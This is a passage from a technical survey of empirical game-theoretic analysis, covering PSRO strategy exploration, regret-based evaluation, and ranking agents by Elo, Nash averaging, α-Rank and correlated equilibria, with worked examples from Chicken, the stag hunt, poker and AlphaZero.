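Researchers usually compare how well solvers explore by plotting the regret of PSRO's solution after each round. Much of the early work, including the original PSRO paper, applied each solver to its own empirical games and compared the curves. Wang and colleagues showed that this can be badly misleading, because the regret depends both on how useful the strategies are and on how well the solver combines them.

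Comparing the strategy sets that different methods find is fair only if the same solver is applied to each. In the game of A, B and C, both fictitious play and the double oracle algorithm have found A and C after one round. Fictitious play's even mixture of the two has a regret of 1.5, while their Nash equilibrium has a regret of 2, so fictitious play looks better even though both methods have found the same strategies. Fictitious play then adds B one round later than the double oracle algorithm. When it does, its mixture still has a regret of about 1, even though the set now contains the exact equilibrium.

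The mistake also mattered in Leduc poker, a simplified card game that PSRO researchers often use as a test. When Wang and colleagues judged each method by its own solver, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than Nash. When they applied a Nash solver to both sets of strategies, there was little difference. Applying projected replicator dynamics to both sets gave lower regrets and showed that exploring with it had a small but consistent advantage. They recommend judging all methods with the same solver, whichever finds the lowest regrets.

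Ideally, the analyst would look for the mixture with the lowest regret that the available strategies allow. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman called this the minimum-regret constrained profile. If $X$ is the set of strategies found so far and $\epsilon$ measures regret in the base game, it is

$$\sigma^X=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(X)}\ \epsilon(\sigma)$$

where $\Delta(X)$ contains every profile, pure or mixed, that uses only strategies in $X$. Its regret can never rise as the set grows. Every old profile is still available after an addition, and its regret in the base game hasn't changed, so the minimum either stays the same or falls. In the game with four strategies, the regret of the equilibrium goes 3, 4, 5, 0, while the minimum goes 3, 3, 3, 0, because both players can keep using strategy 1 until strategy 4 arrives.

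The equilibrium of a restricted game can have much higher regret than the best mixture of the same strategies. Wang and colleagues generated zero-sum games with 200 strategies and payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. In five games restricted to nine strategies, the equilibrium had an average regret of 412, summed over the two players, compared with 132 for the best mixture.

The minimum is hard to compute. Each regret calculation needs a best response in the base game, which may require a full training run, and the search over mixtures can get stuck at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues also tried an approximation that takes less computation because it needs best responses only to pure profiles. It averaged 172 in the same five games.

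Even an analyst who could compute the minimum-regret profile might not want to train against it, because the best response may not be a new strategy. With only A and C available, each player in that profile chooses C about 59% of the time, and the regret is 1.22. B and C are both best responses to this mixture, so an oracle may return C, which adds nothing. Training against the Nash equilibrium finds B at once, even though that equilibrium has a higher regret.

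In large games the analyst often can't compute exact regrets. A common substitute is to pool the strategies from all the methods and check only for deviations within the pool. This can reverse the ranking of the methods, because the pool can lack the strategies that would expose a method's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found such a reversal in their poker experiments, where fictitious play had higher true regret than its rivals but lower regret within the pool.

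### How exploration selects equilibria

Low regret doesn't show which other equilibria are missing. If PSRO starts the stag hunt with hunting hare as each hunter's only strategy, it stops immediately with zero regret, because the best response to hare is hare, and each hunter gets 2. If it had started with stag, it would also have stopped immediately, but with 4 each. No rule for choosing among equilibria can help in the first case, because the empirical game contains only one.

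In Chicken, the order of training can have the same effect. If both drivers start with swerving as their only strategy and Row trains first, the loop ends at the equilibrium Row prefers, as a best-response search does when it tests Row's deviation first. If both train at the same time, both learn to dare, and the table contains all three equilibria.

In *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2024) train PSRO's learner on objectives other than the player's own payoff, including one related to social welfare, the players' total payoff. They find that the choice of objective affects exploration, including in large games where an attacker and a defender contest a computer network. They also connect the welfare objective to Berge equilibrium, in which each player's strategy serves the other players' interests instead of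 the player's own.

The stag hunt shows how heavily a learner may have to weight the other player's payoff. Against a hunter who hunts hare, switching from hare to stag reduces the learner's payoff from 2 to 0 and raises the other's from 2 to 3. The total falls from 4 to 3, so a learner that maximizes the total still hunts hare. If the learner multiplies the other's payoff by a weight $w$, stag earns $3w$ and hare earns $2 + 2w$, so the learner chooses stag only if $w$ is more than 2. Once stag is in the table, the analyst goes back to ordinary payoffs. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are then equilibria, and the analyst still has to select the better one, (stag, stag).

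A related method learns from past good outcomes. In *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman build a policy in each round that imitates behavior from high-welfare play. They then train the usual response to the current solution, but push it to resemble that policy. This skews PSRO toward equilibria with higher welfare. But it can't help the two hare hunters, because their records contain no stag hunting to imitate.

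Other researchers change the empirical game itself. A payoff table treats a policy as a single choice and leaves out the order of moves, which can make an empty threat look effective. Suppose Row moves first in Chicken and Column sees the move. If Column plans to dare whatever Row does, Row's best response is to swerve, and the result is a Nash equilibrium that gives Row 2 and Column 7. But if Row dared, Column would get 2 by swerving and 0 by daring, so the threat isn't credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that can stand as a game of its own, including parts the players never reach. In this example, the only subgame perfect outcome is that Row dares and Column swerves.

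Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, keep the empirical game as a tree to apply this refinement. Each branch stands for a trained policy, which the player follows until the next decision point in the tree. Adding every new policy at every decision point would have produced as many as 3,000 or 4,000 decision points after five rounds. They therefore add each new policy at a fixed number of points per round, favoring those where it gains the most.

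They tested the method on a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide five to seven items. Each player has private values for the items and a private outside offer to fall back on. The tree version reached lower regret than ordinary PSRO even when it added each policy at only one decision point. When it added each policy at four or eight points, training against a subgame perfect equilibrium reduced regret faster than training against an ordinary Nash equilibrium, even when they used Nash to evaluate the result. Adding policies at more points worked less well because the same simulation budget had to cover more branches.

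Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria with empty threats make poor training targets because they are easy to exploit in the full game. This is plausible, but the evidence is not yet strong. They compared the two solvers at five settings on two measures, making ten comparisons. The clearest results had p-values of 0.006 and 0.007, just above the 0.005 that a strict correction for ten comparisons would require. The advantage was less consistent at the other settings.

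## Ranking agents against a Nash equilibrium, 2007–2018

An analyst can use a payoff table to judge the strategies in it as well as to predict what rational players would do. In the 2000s, research groups entered new trading agents in tournaments every year and wanted to know which were best. Match results alone only partly show this, because an agent's score depends on which opponents it meets.

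### Scores that depend on the pool

The simplest score is an average win rate. The usual alternative is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how easily both scores go wrong. Suppose three agents behave like rock, paper and scissors, except that each beats its victim only 90% of the time. All three have the same average and the same Elo rating. The last two columns show what happens when somebody adds an exact copy of Rock:

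| | Beats Rock | Beats Paper | Beats Scissors | Average | Elo | Average with two Rocks | Elo with two Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | – | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| **Paper** | 90% | – | 10% | 50% | 0 | 63% | +72 |
| **Scissors** | 10% | 90% | – | 50% | 0 | 37% | −72 |

Paper hasn't improved. It leads only because the pool now has an extra opponent that it usually beats. Elo even gives it a 70% chance against Scissors, which actually beats it nine times out of ten. (Balduzzi and colleagues print ratings of ±63, but their own condition, that each agent's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, gives about ±72.)

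Such cycles also occur among real programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo with extra numbers for each agent to represent cycles, which corrected both predictions. But Lanctot, Larson and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) that copies of an agent can still distort the extended ratings.

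### Regret against an equilibrium

Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, proposed testing each agent against opponents who play a Nash equilibrium. If $\sigma^*$ is a symmetric equilibrium, the score of strategy $s$ is

$$\text{NE-regret}(s)=\max_{s'}u(s',\sigma^*)-u(s,\sigma^*)$$

The regret of a strategy $s$ is what a player loses by using $s$ instead of a best response when everyone else plays $\sigma^*$. Beating weak opponents does not lower an agent's regret unless those opponents are part of the equilibrium. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) defends this on the grounds that agents are less likely to meet obviously flawed opponents in practice, and adds that an analyst who expects opponents to be flawed in a particular way should measure regret against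 those opponents instead.

Jordan and colleagues applied the measure to the supply-chain tournaments of 2005 and 2006, using more than 12,000 simulated games. The equilibrium they found among the 2006 agents mixed TacTex, PhantAgent and the version of Deep Maize that had played in the semifinals. They ranked eleven agents from both years against this equilibrium, including agents that had never played each other.

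The ranking put the 2005 version of TacTex last, with a regret of 5.96 million dollars, although it had won that year's final. Mertacor, third in the same final, had a regret of only 0.57 million, lower than the 0.95 million of the Deep Maize version that finished third in 2006. The Michigan team had changed Deep Maize between the semifinals and the final. The older version was in the equilibrium, with zero regret, so the team had apparently entered the weaker version in the final.

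The result for TacTex is weak evidence that the 2005 winner was a poor agent. In the tournament, TacTex learned from one game to the next, which the simulated version couldn't do, and the simulations used the 2006 rules. Agents also did badly against copies of themselves. They faced copies only in the simulations, where the researchers had reduced the six players to three pairs, so every agent played against at least one copy. The comparison between the two versions of Deep Maize is more convincing, since both came from the same team and the same year.

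### Nash averaging

Jordan and colleagues found only one symmetric equilibrium in the 2006 game. For games with several equilibria, they suggested averaging an agent's scores over them, but gave no rule for the weights. Balduzzi and colleagues instead proposed a method called Nash averaging, which picks a single equilibrium.

They first convert win rates to log-odds:

$$A_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

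A 90% win rate becomes 2.2, a 10% win rate becomes −2.2, and an even contest becomes 0. The matrix is antisymmetric ($A_{ij}=-A_{ji}$). Two imaginary players then each choose an agent, possibly at random, and the row player receives the corresponding entry from the column player. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is 0. A mixture $p$ of agents is an equilibrium strategy if no agent has a positive expected payoff against it.

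If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

which is larger the more evenly $p$ spreads its probability. Only one equilibrium can have the maximum. In a zero-sum game, the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and the average of two different mixtures with equal entropy has higher entropy than either. Each agent's score is its expected payoff against this equilibrium $p^*$:

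$$n_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Because the value of the game is 0, this is the agent's NE-regret with the sign reversed.

With two copies of Rock, the matrix is:

| | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock 1** | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Rock 2** | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Paper** | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| **Scissors** | −2.2 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

Paper and Scissors each have probability 1/3 in every equilibrium, and the two Rocks can share the remaining 1/3 in any way. Entropy is highest when each Rock has probability 1/6. All four agents then score 0, as the original three did.

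A copy of an agent has the same row and column as the original, so an opponent's expected payoff depends only on the total probability of the two. Adding their probabilities therefore turns any equilibrium of the larger game into an equilibrium of the original game. If the original game has only one equilibrium, every agent faces the same opponents as before and keeps the same score. This property is called clone invariance. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in several fields, including voting theory, have discovered it independently.

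Balduzzi and colleagues state the result for all antisymmetric matrices, but it can fail when the original game has several equilibria. Suppose X and Y are exactly even with each other, and both beat W and Z:

| | Against X | Against Y | Score with one X | Score with two copies of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| **Z** | −1 | −5 | −3 | −2.33 |

Any mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium, so the maximum-entropy rule gives each probability 1/2. If a second copy of X is added, the rule gives each of the three agents 1/3, which raises X's total to 2/3. W and Z then swap ranks, although neither agent has changed. This should be uncommon, because measured win rates are rarely exactly even, but it could happen in games where strong programs always draw.

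### Agents against tasks

The same idea works when agents are scored on tasks instead of playing each other. One player picks an agent to maximize the score, and the other picks a task to minimize it. An agent's Nash average is its expected score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which a benchmark gains a fourth task that is nearly a copy of the third:

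| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| **Agent B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| **Agent C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The extra task moves A from first place to last, but it changes nothing under Nash averaging. In the equilibrium for the first three tasks, the agent player picks A with probability 0.61 and C otherwise, while the task player picks task 1 with probability 0.70 and task 3 otherwise. Against this mix of tasks, A and C both score 85.06, and B scores 85. The agent player's mixture would average 85.27 on the near-copy, so the task player has no reason to use it.

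But the task player also leaves out task 2, which is A's best task and has no copy. In real benchmarks, many more tasks go unused. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and the equilibrium used only four of the games. When they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, the equilibrium again used four games, only one of which was among the original four. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weighting away from the user, so an evaluator who cares about all 54 games can't make them all count.

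The scores must also be on comparable scales. Lanctot and colleagues found that, on the raw Atari scores, the task player would always choose the skiing game because its scores are large negative numbers. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, but the choice of scale still affects the result. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each agent one of four grades on each game, according to its quartile.

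### Ties and sudden jumps

Every strategy in the support of a Nash equilibrium earns the same payoff, so the best agents always tie if the equilibrium mixes several of them. In their Atari study of 20 agents, Balduzzi and colleagues found that a human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans and that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs. Their criticism of the benchmark is reasonable, but the tie is weak evidence about overall ability, because it follows from choosing the games that even out the best agents.

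Nash averaging can also produce a tie when there is a clear winner. In the smaller Atari study, an agent called Rainbow beat each of the seven others on a majority of the games, but Nash averaging placed it in a four-way tie. On AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models, GPT-4 came first on every task but one. Nash averaging gave that task 86.5% of the weight, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

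*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats the tied agents in the equilibrium's support as joint winners. This makes sense for deciding which models to keep available, but not for picking a single one.

Small changes in the data can also change agents' scores a lot. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C beats A 50.1% of the time, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If A beats C 50.1% of the time instead, A beats both of the others and the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B's score then drops to −1.5, which moves it from a tie for first place to last. The containment theorem still limits the regret of the estimated equilibrium, but it doesn't limit how much an individual agent's score can change.

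*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that when an evaluator estimates the equilibrium from sampled results, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, so more data helps slowly. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator would have to know whether A's win rate against C is above or below 50%, which takes about a million games if the true rate is 50.1%.

Ma and colleagues add a penalty for uneven mixtures, so that a small change in the payoffs can only move the equilibrium a little. However, the penalty breaks clone invariance. If Rock-Paper-Scissors has a second copy of Rock, the penalty favors spreading probability evenly over all four strategies, so the two copies together get more than a third.

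### Beyond zero-sum games

Li and Wellman wanted to rank training algorithms on negotiation games, which are not zero-sum. They find the maximum-entropy symmetric equilibrium of a two-player game with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\sigma}\quad & \sum_s \sigma(s)\ln\sigma(s)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_s=\sum_{s'}\sigma(s')\,u(s,s'),\qquad u_s\le u^*,\\
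& u^*-u_s\le U\,b_s,\qquad \sigma(s)\le 1-b_s,\\
& \sum_s\sigma(s)=1,\qquad \sigma(s)\ge 0,\qquad b_s\in\{0,1\}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $u_s$ is what strategy $s$ earns against the mixture, $u^*$ is the equilibrium payoff, and $U$ is the largest difference between any two payoffs. If $b_s$ is 1, $s$ is outside the support, so $\sigma(s)$ must be 0 and $s$ may earn less than $u^*$. If $b_s$ is 0, $s$ must earn exactly $u^*$. The constraints allow only symmetric Nash equilibria, and minimizing the sum maximizes the entropy.

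The entropy function is curved, which makes the program slow to solve, so Li and Wellman approximate it with straight segments. With $K$ segments, the error is at most $1/(eK)$ per strategy. They compared 17 algorithms and allowed a total error of 0.05, which by their formula requires 126 segments per strategy. Choosing the support is harder, since 17 strategies have 131,071 possible supports. Li and Wellman consider the method practical only for two-player games of modest size.

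In Chicken, the program's only solution is the mixed equilibrium, where each driver earns 14/3. This is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, but it would still be the solution without the restriction to symmetric equilibria, because the pure equilibria have zero entropy. Swerving and daring earn the same against a driver who plays the mixed equilibrium, so the two strategies tie with zero regret.

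The rule doesn't always select a single equilibrium outside zero-sum games. The uniqueness proof requires the average of two equilibria to be an equilibrium, which isn't true in Chicken. If we average the two pure equilibria, each driver swerves half the time, but a driver then earns 4 by swerving and only 3.5 by daring. Li and Wellman note that there can be several maximum-entropy equilibria, though the rule still narrows the choice considerably. Marris and colleagues add that earlier clone-invariant ratings worked only in two-player zero-sum games because selecting an equilibrium is difficult.

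Li and Wellman argue that a higher-entropy equilibrium rewards agents that are robust to a wide range of rational opponents. Chicken is a counterexample. In its two pure equilibria, the opponent either always dares or always swerves. Swerving has a regret of 0 against the driver who dares and 1 against the one who swerves, averaging 0.5. Daring has regrets of 2 and 0, averaging 1. If robustness means doing well against both opponents, swerving is better, and averaging over equilibria, as Jordan and colleagues suggested, would show this. Swerving and daring score equally against the maximum-entropy equilibrium because its probabilities make a driver indifferent between them.

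Even in zero-sum games, there is only modest evidence that the maximum-entropy equilibrium is more robust than others. Leal tested equilibria against flawed opponents, and the maximum-entropy one did better in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the card game. In games without a sequence of moves, no equilibrium did better overall. All the differences were smaller than 0.02.

Maximizing entropy can also select an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. In Nash's matching game, two players get 1 each if they match and −10 each if they don't. Maximizing entropy selects the equilibrium in which both toss a coin and expect −4.5 each, although they would each get 1 by matching on either choice. An agent that always makes the same choice also expects −4.5 against an opponent who tosses a coin, so its NE-regret is zero, even though it would always match a copy of itself.

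## Ranking by evolutionary dynamics, 2019–2025

To rank agents by NE-regret, an analyst has to find a Nash equilibrium and, if there are several, choose one. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking agents without Nash equilibria, because computing one is PPAD-complete in general, a game can have many, and agents that adapt to each other may never reach one. Replicator dynamics, for example, can cycle, and can even be chaotic in two-player games with three strategies each.

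Their alternative is to work out where players would spend their time if they kept adapting forever. Young had used this idea in 1993 to select equilibria in a study of how conventions evolve. Suppose the drivers in Chicken change strategy one at a time, only when they gain by it. Once they reach (dare, swerve) they stay there, so the outcome depends on where they started. If they also switch by mistake with a small probability ε, they eventually visit all four profiles, and the long-run share of time at each no longer depends on the start. The stochastically stable states are the profiles whose share doesn't vanish as ε goes to zero. In Chicken these are the two pure equilibria, because drivers leave them only by mistake.

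### How α-Rank works

α-Rank starts from a response graph, which has a node for every pure profile. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make the switch and gain by it. In Chicken, arrows lead from mutual swerving and from mutual daring to both pure equilibria, and no arrow leaves either equilibrium.

A model of evolution turns the arrows into probabilities. Each player becomes a population of $m$ individuals who all use the same strategy. Occasionally one individual, a mutant, tries a different one. Individuals then compare payoffs with others in their population. If another strategy earns $\Delta$ more than an individual's own, the individual copies it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. Mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over its population before the next mutant appears.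 Between mutations, every population is therefore uniform, and the system's state is a pure profile.

At each step, the number of mutants is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ times as likely to fall as to rise. The probability that the new strategy takes over, its fixation probability, is then

$$\rho(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}e^{-l\alpha\Delta}}=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a strategy that earns 1 more takes over 9.6% of the time, one that earns the same 2% of the time, and one that earns 1 less 0.07% of the time.

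The profiles and these probabilities form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. If $s$ and $s'$ differ in one player's strategy and that player gains $\Delta$ by switching, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$C(s,s')=\frac{\rho(\Delta)}{\sum_k(|S_k|-1)}$$

The denominator counts the available one-player switches, which are all equally likely to be tried. With the remaining probability, the chain stays where it is. If α is finite, even a harmful switch can succeed, so the chain can reach any profile from any other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution $\pi$, which satisfies $\pi C=\pi$ and gives the long-run share of time at each profile. These shares, or masses, are the α-Rank scores. The analyst computes them for increasing values of α until the ranking stops changing.

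In Chicken, a driver gains 1 by leaving mutual swerving and 2 by leaving mutual daring. Dividing $\rho(-\Delta)$ by $\rho(\Delta)$ gives $e^{-(m-1)\alpha\Delta}$. With $m=50$, the chain therefore spends $e^{-49\alpha}$ times as long at mutual swerving as at either pure equilibrium, and $e^{-98\alpha}$ times as long at mutual daring:

| α | Both swerve | Each pure equilibrium | Both dare | Average payoff |
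|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.75 |
| 0.01 | 20.5% | 33.5% | 12.6% | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 0.003% | 4.51 |
| Very large | 0% | 50% | 0% | 4.5 |

For large α, each driver earns 7 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 from the mixed equilibrium. The 4.5 also requires both drivers to be at the same equilibrium at the same time. If they tossed coins independently, they would average only 3.75.

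### Only the direction of the arrows matters

As α grows, the fixation probability approaches 1 for any gain and 0 for any loss. The chain then follows the arrows until it enters a sink component, a group of profiles that players can move among, but not leave, by improving switches. A sink component with one profile is a pure equilibrium. Larger ones contain cycles, and their profiles need not be equilibria.

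When α is large, the size of a gain no longer matters. Suppose Rock beats Scissors by 1, Paper beats Rock by 0.5 and Scissors beats Paper by only 0.1. The Nash equilibrium plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. Omidshafiei and colleagues report a biased game with this equilibrium, in which α-Rank gives all three strategies a score of 1/3 at large α. At intermediate values, the population plays Paper most often, because Scissors' advantage over Paper is so small that Scissors takes over slowly.

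There is also a single-population version for symmetric two-player games, whose states are single agents instead of profiles. It works well for win rates but can give badly wrong rankings in other games, because individuals compare the payoffs they got from playing each other. In Chicken, a driver who dares against one who swerves gets 7 to the other's 2, so daring takes over and gets a score of 1. But mutual daring gives both drivers 0 and isn't an equilibrium. The two-population version avoids this problem by comparing individuals who face the same opponent.

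### Fifty-six versions of AlphaZero

Omidshafiei and colleagues used the single-population version to rank 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, from different points in its chess training. The payoffs were the win rates between every pair. These snapshots came top:

| Training completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
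| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

Later snapshots generally did better, but the one at 86.4% ranked above those at 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. If the final snapshot had clearly beaten all the others, it would have had nearly all the mass at high α, as the full version of AlphaGo did in a ranking against six reduced versions. Its score of 0.39 therefore suggests cycles or near-ties among the late snapshots. The maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium also favored late snapshots, though the two methods ranked some of them differently.

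The exact order is weaker evidence, because one reversed arrow can change it and the method treated the measured win rates as exact. The scores also give little information about agents outside the sink component. All six reduced versions of AlphaGo scored 0, although some were much stronger than others. Marris and colleagues call this kind of score a mass rating, since it measures an agent's share of the distribution rather than its payoff.

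An agent's score also depends on which other agents are in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy scores 1/3. Adding a copy of Rock changes the scores at large α to 0.2 for each Rock, 0.4 for Paper and 0.2 for Scissors. Paper now ranks first because the chain can enter it from two strategies but can still leave it only for Scissors.

### How many games a ranking needs

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, studied how sampling error affects two versions of α-Rank. One uses a large but finite α. The other takes α to infinity, so that every improving switch has the same probability, and adds a small chance of harmful switches to keep the stationary distribution unique.

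The infinite version is exact if every arrow points the right way. Suppose payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, and any switch by one player changes that player's expected payoff by at least $d$. With $K$ players and $P$ profiles, all the arrows are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of runs of each profile exceeds

$$\frac{8M^2\ln(2PK/\delta)}{d^2}$$

In Chicken, $d=1$. If payoffs from single runs lie between 0 and 7, subtracting 3.5 from every payoff gives $M=3.5$ without changing any arrow. The formula then requires 566 runs per profile for 95% confidence. In the three-bidder auction, two payoffs differ by 0.1, so if payoffs from single runs can vary over a range of 100, the formula would require about 16 million runs per profile.

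The paper's guarantee for finite $\alpha$ is far too loose to use for planning. For Chicken with $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=50$, it requires more than $10^{42}$ runs per profile to get every mass within 0.05 of its true value with the same confidence. But in the paper's experiments on simulated soccer and poker, about 1,000 samples per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings.

Analysts rarely know the smallest gap in advance, so Rowland and colleagues proposed ResponseGraphUCB, which keeps sampling until the confidence intervals of the two payoffs behind each arrow no longer overlap. The algorithm would never finish if two payoffs were exactly equal, and near-ties can use up a limited number of samples. In the soccer game, which had ten agents and a cap of 100,000 samples, requiring more confidence sometimes produced more wrong arrows because the algorithm used most of its samples on a few close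 comparisons and left many others unresolved.

### The choice of α can select the equilibrium

Once the analyst has fixed α and the population size $m$, α-Rank has a unique stationary distribution and so, as Omidshafiei and colleagues say, no equilibrium selection problem. However, the finite-α and infinite-α versions can give very different answers. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1 by leaving (stag, stag) and 2 by leaving (hare, hare). The infinite-α version does not depend on the size of these losses and gives each equilibrium half the mass. The finite-α version selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, (hare, hare), giving it 99% of the mass with $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=50$, and closer to 100% with a larger α.

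The finite version can also magnify sampling error, as risk dominance does. If an analyst estimates Row's payoff from daring against a swerving driver in Chicken as 7.1 instead of 7, the infinite version still gives each pure equilibrium half the mass, because no arrow has changed direction. The finite version gives Row's preferred equilibrium 62% of the mass at $\alpha=0.1$ and 99% at $\alpha=1$, so raising $\alpha$ until the ranking settles magnifies the error further.

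### Training against α-Rank

Because α-Rank applies to games with many players, it is a natural candidate for choosing training opponents in PSRO. Its computing time grows only with the cube of the number of profiles, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players. *α^α-Rank* (2019) disputes the claim that the method is tractable and uses stochastic optimization to scale it up.

Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, found that α-Rank and ordinary best responses can work badly together. Their example is a zero-sum game in which X narrowly beats everything else. With numbers filled in, the row player's payoffs are:

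| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Starting from C, PSRO adds D, then A, then B. α-Rank then gives A, B, C and D masses of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (Muller and colleagues print 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which don't satisfy the stationary condition but lead to the same conclusion.) The best response to this mixture is C, because it beats B by a huge margin. PSRO already has C, so it stops without finding X, the game's only equilibrium strategy. A Nash solver would have found X, because against an equilibrium of A, B, C and D, X earns 0.1 and none of those four earns more than 0.

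To fix this, Muller and colleagues train a policy to beat as much of the mixture as possible, regardless of the margin. X beats all of it, so the algorithm adds X immediately. They prove that in symmetric two-player games this version of PSRO always reaches at least part of the sink component. In other games it can stop too early unless the training step must return strategies not yet in the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average payoff, so it fits this objective only in some games, such as those where every result is a win or a loss.

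In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank with ordinary best responses reduced regret about as fast as an exact Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, it was the fastest method tested, though an exact Nash solver was too slow to include. These results support using α-Rank to choose training opponents, but they don't show that its top-ranked profiles are good predictions, since Muller and colleagues judged the policies by how close they came to a Nash equilibrium.

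### Joint policies and the link to learning

In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) applied α-Rank to agents that cooperate on a graph-coloring problem with random events. They defined several styles of play, trained a policy for each by reinforcement learning, and simulated combinations of styles to estimate the payoffs. α-Rank then ranked the combinations by how well they resist change. They wanted to help an agent choose a style when its partners have developed theirs independently.

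α-Rank favors combinations that resist change, which is not always a good criterion for teamwork. With a large finite α, it ranks the best combination first if all agents receive the same payoff. But if they have separate payoffs, it can rank a safe combination above a better one, as it does in the stag hunt.

Koliou and Vouros, like Omidshafiei and colleagues, interpret the ranking as a description of long-run behavior. This interpretation depends on how well sink components match the attractors of replicator dynamics, the sets of mixtures that nearby populations settle into. Earlier work had proved that every attractor contains at least one sink component. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture that the two correspond one to one. They constructed a two-player game with two sink components but only one attractor.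 The mismatch arises because the response graph shows one player at a time switching completely from one strategy to another, while in replicator dynamics all the populations can shift gradually together, which can carry them out of a sink component.

Sink components match the places where replicator dynamics settles in zero-sum games and in potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from switching. Chicken is a potential game, so replicator dynamics settles in its two sink components when each driver has a separate population. In other games, an analyst who wants to predict how learning agents will behave should simulate the learning as well as compute the ranking.

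## Correlated equilibria as a selection rule, 2021–2022

At large α, α-Rank splits Chicken evenly between the two pure equilibria, which requires the drivers to coordinate, for example by following a traffic light. Aumann proposed a general version of this idea in 1974, as Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. A trusted mediator, which can be a person or a program, draws a pure profile from a distribution that everybody knows and privately recommends to each player that player's part of the profile. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

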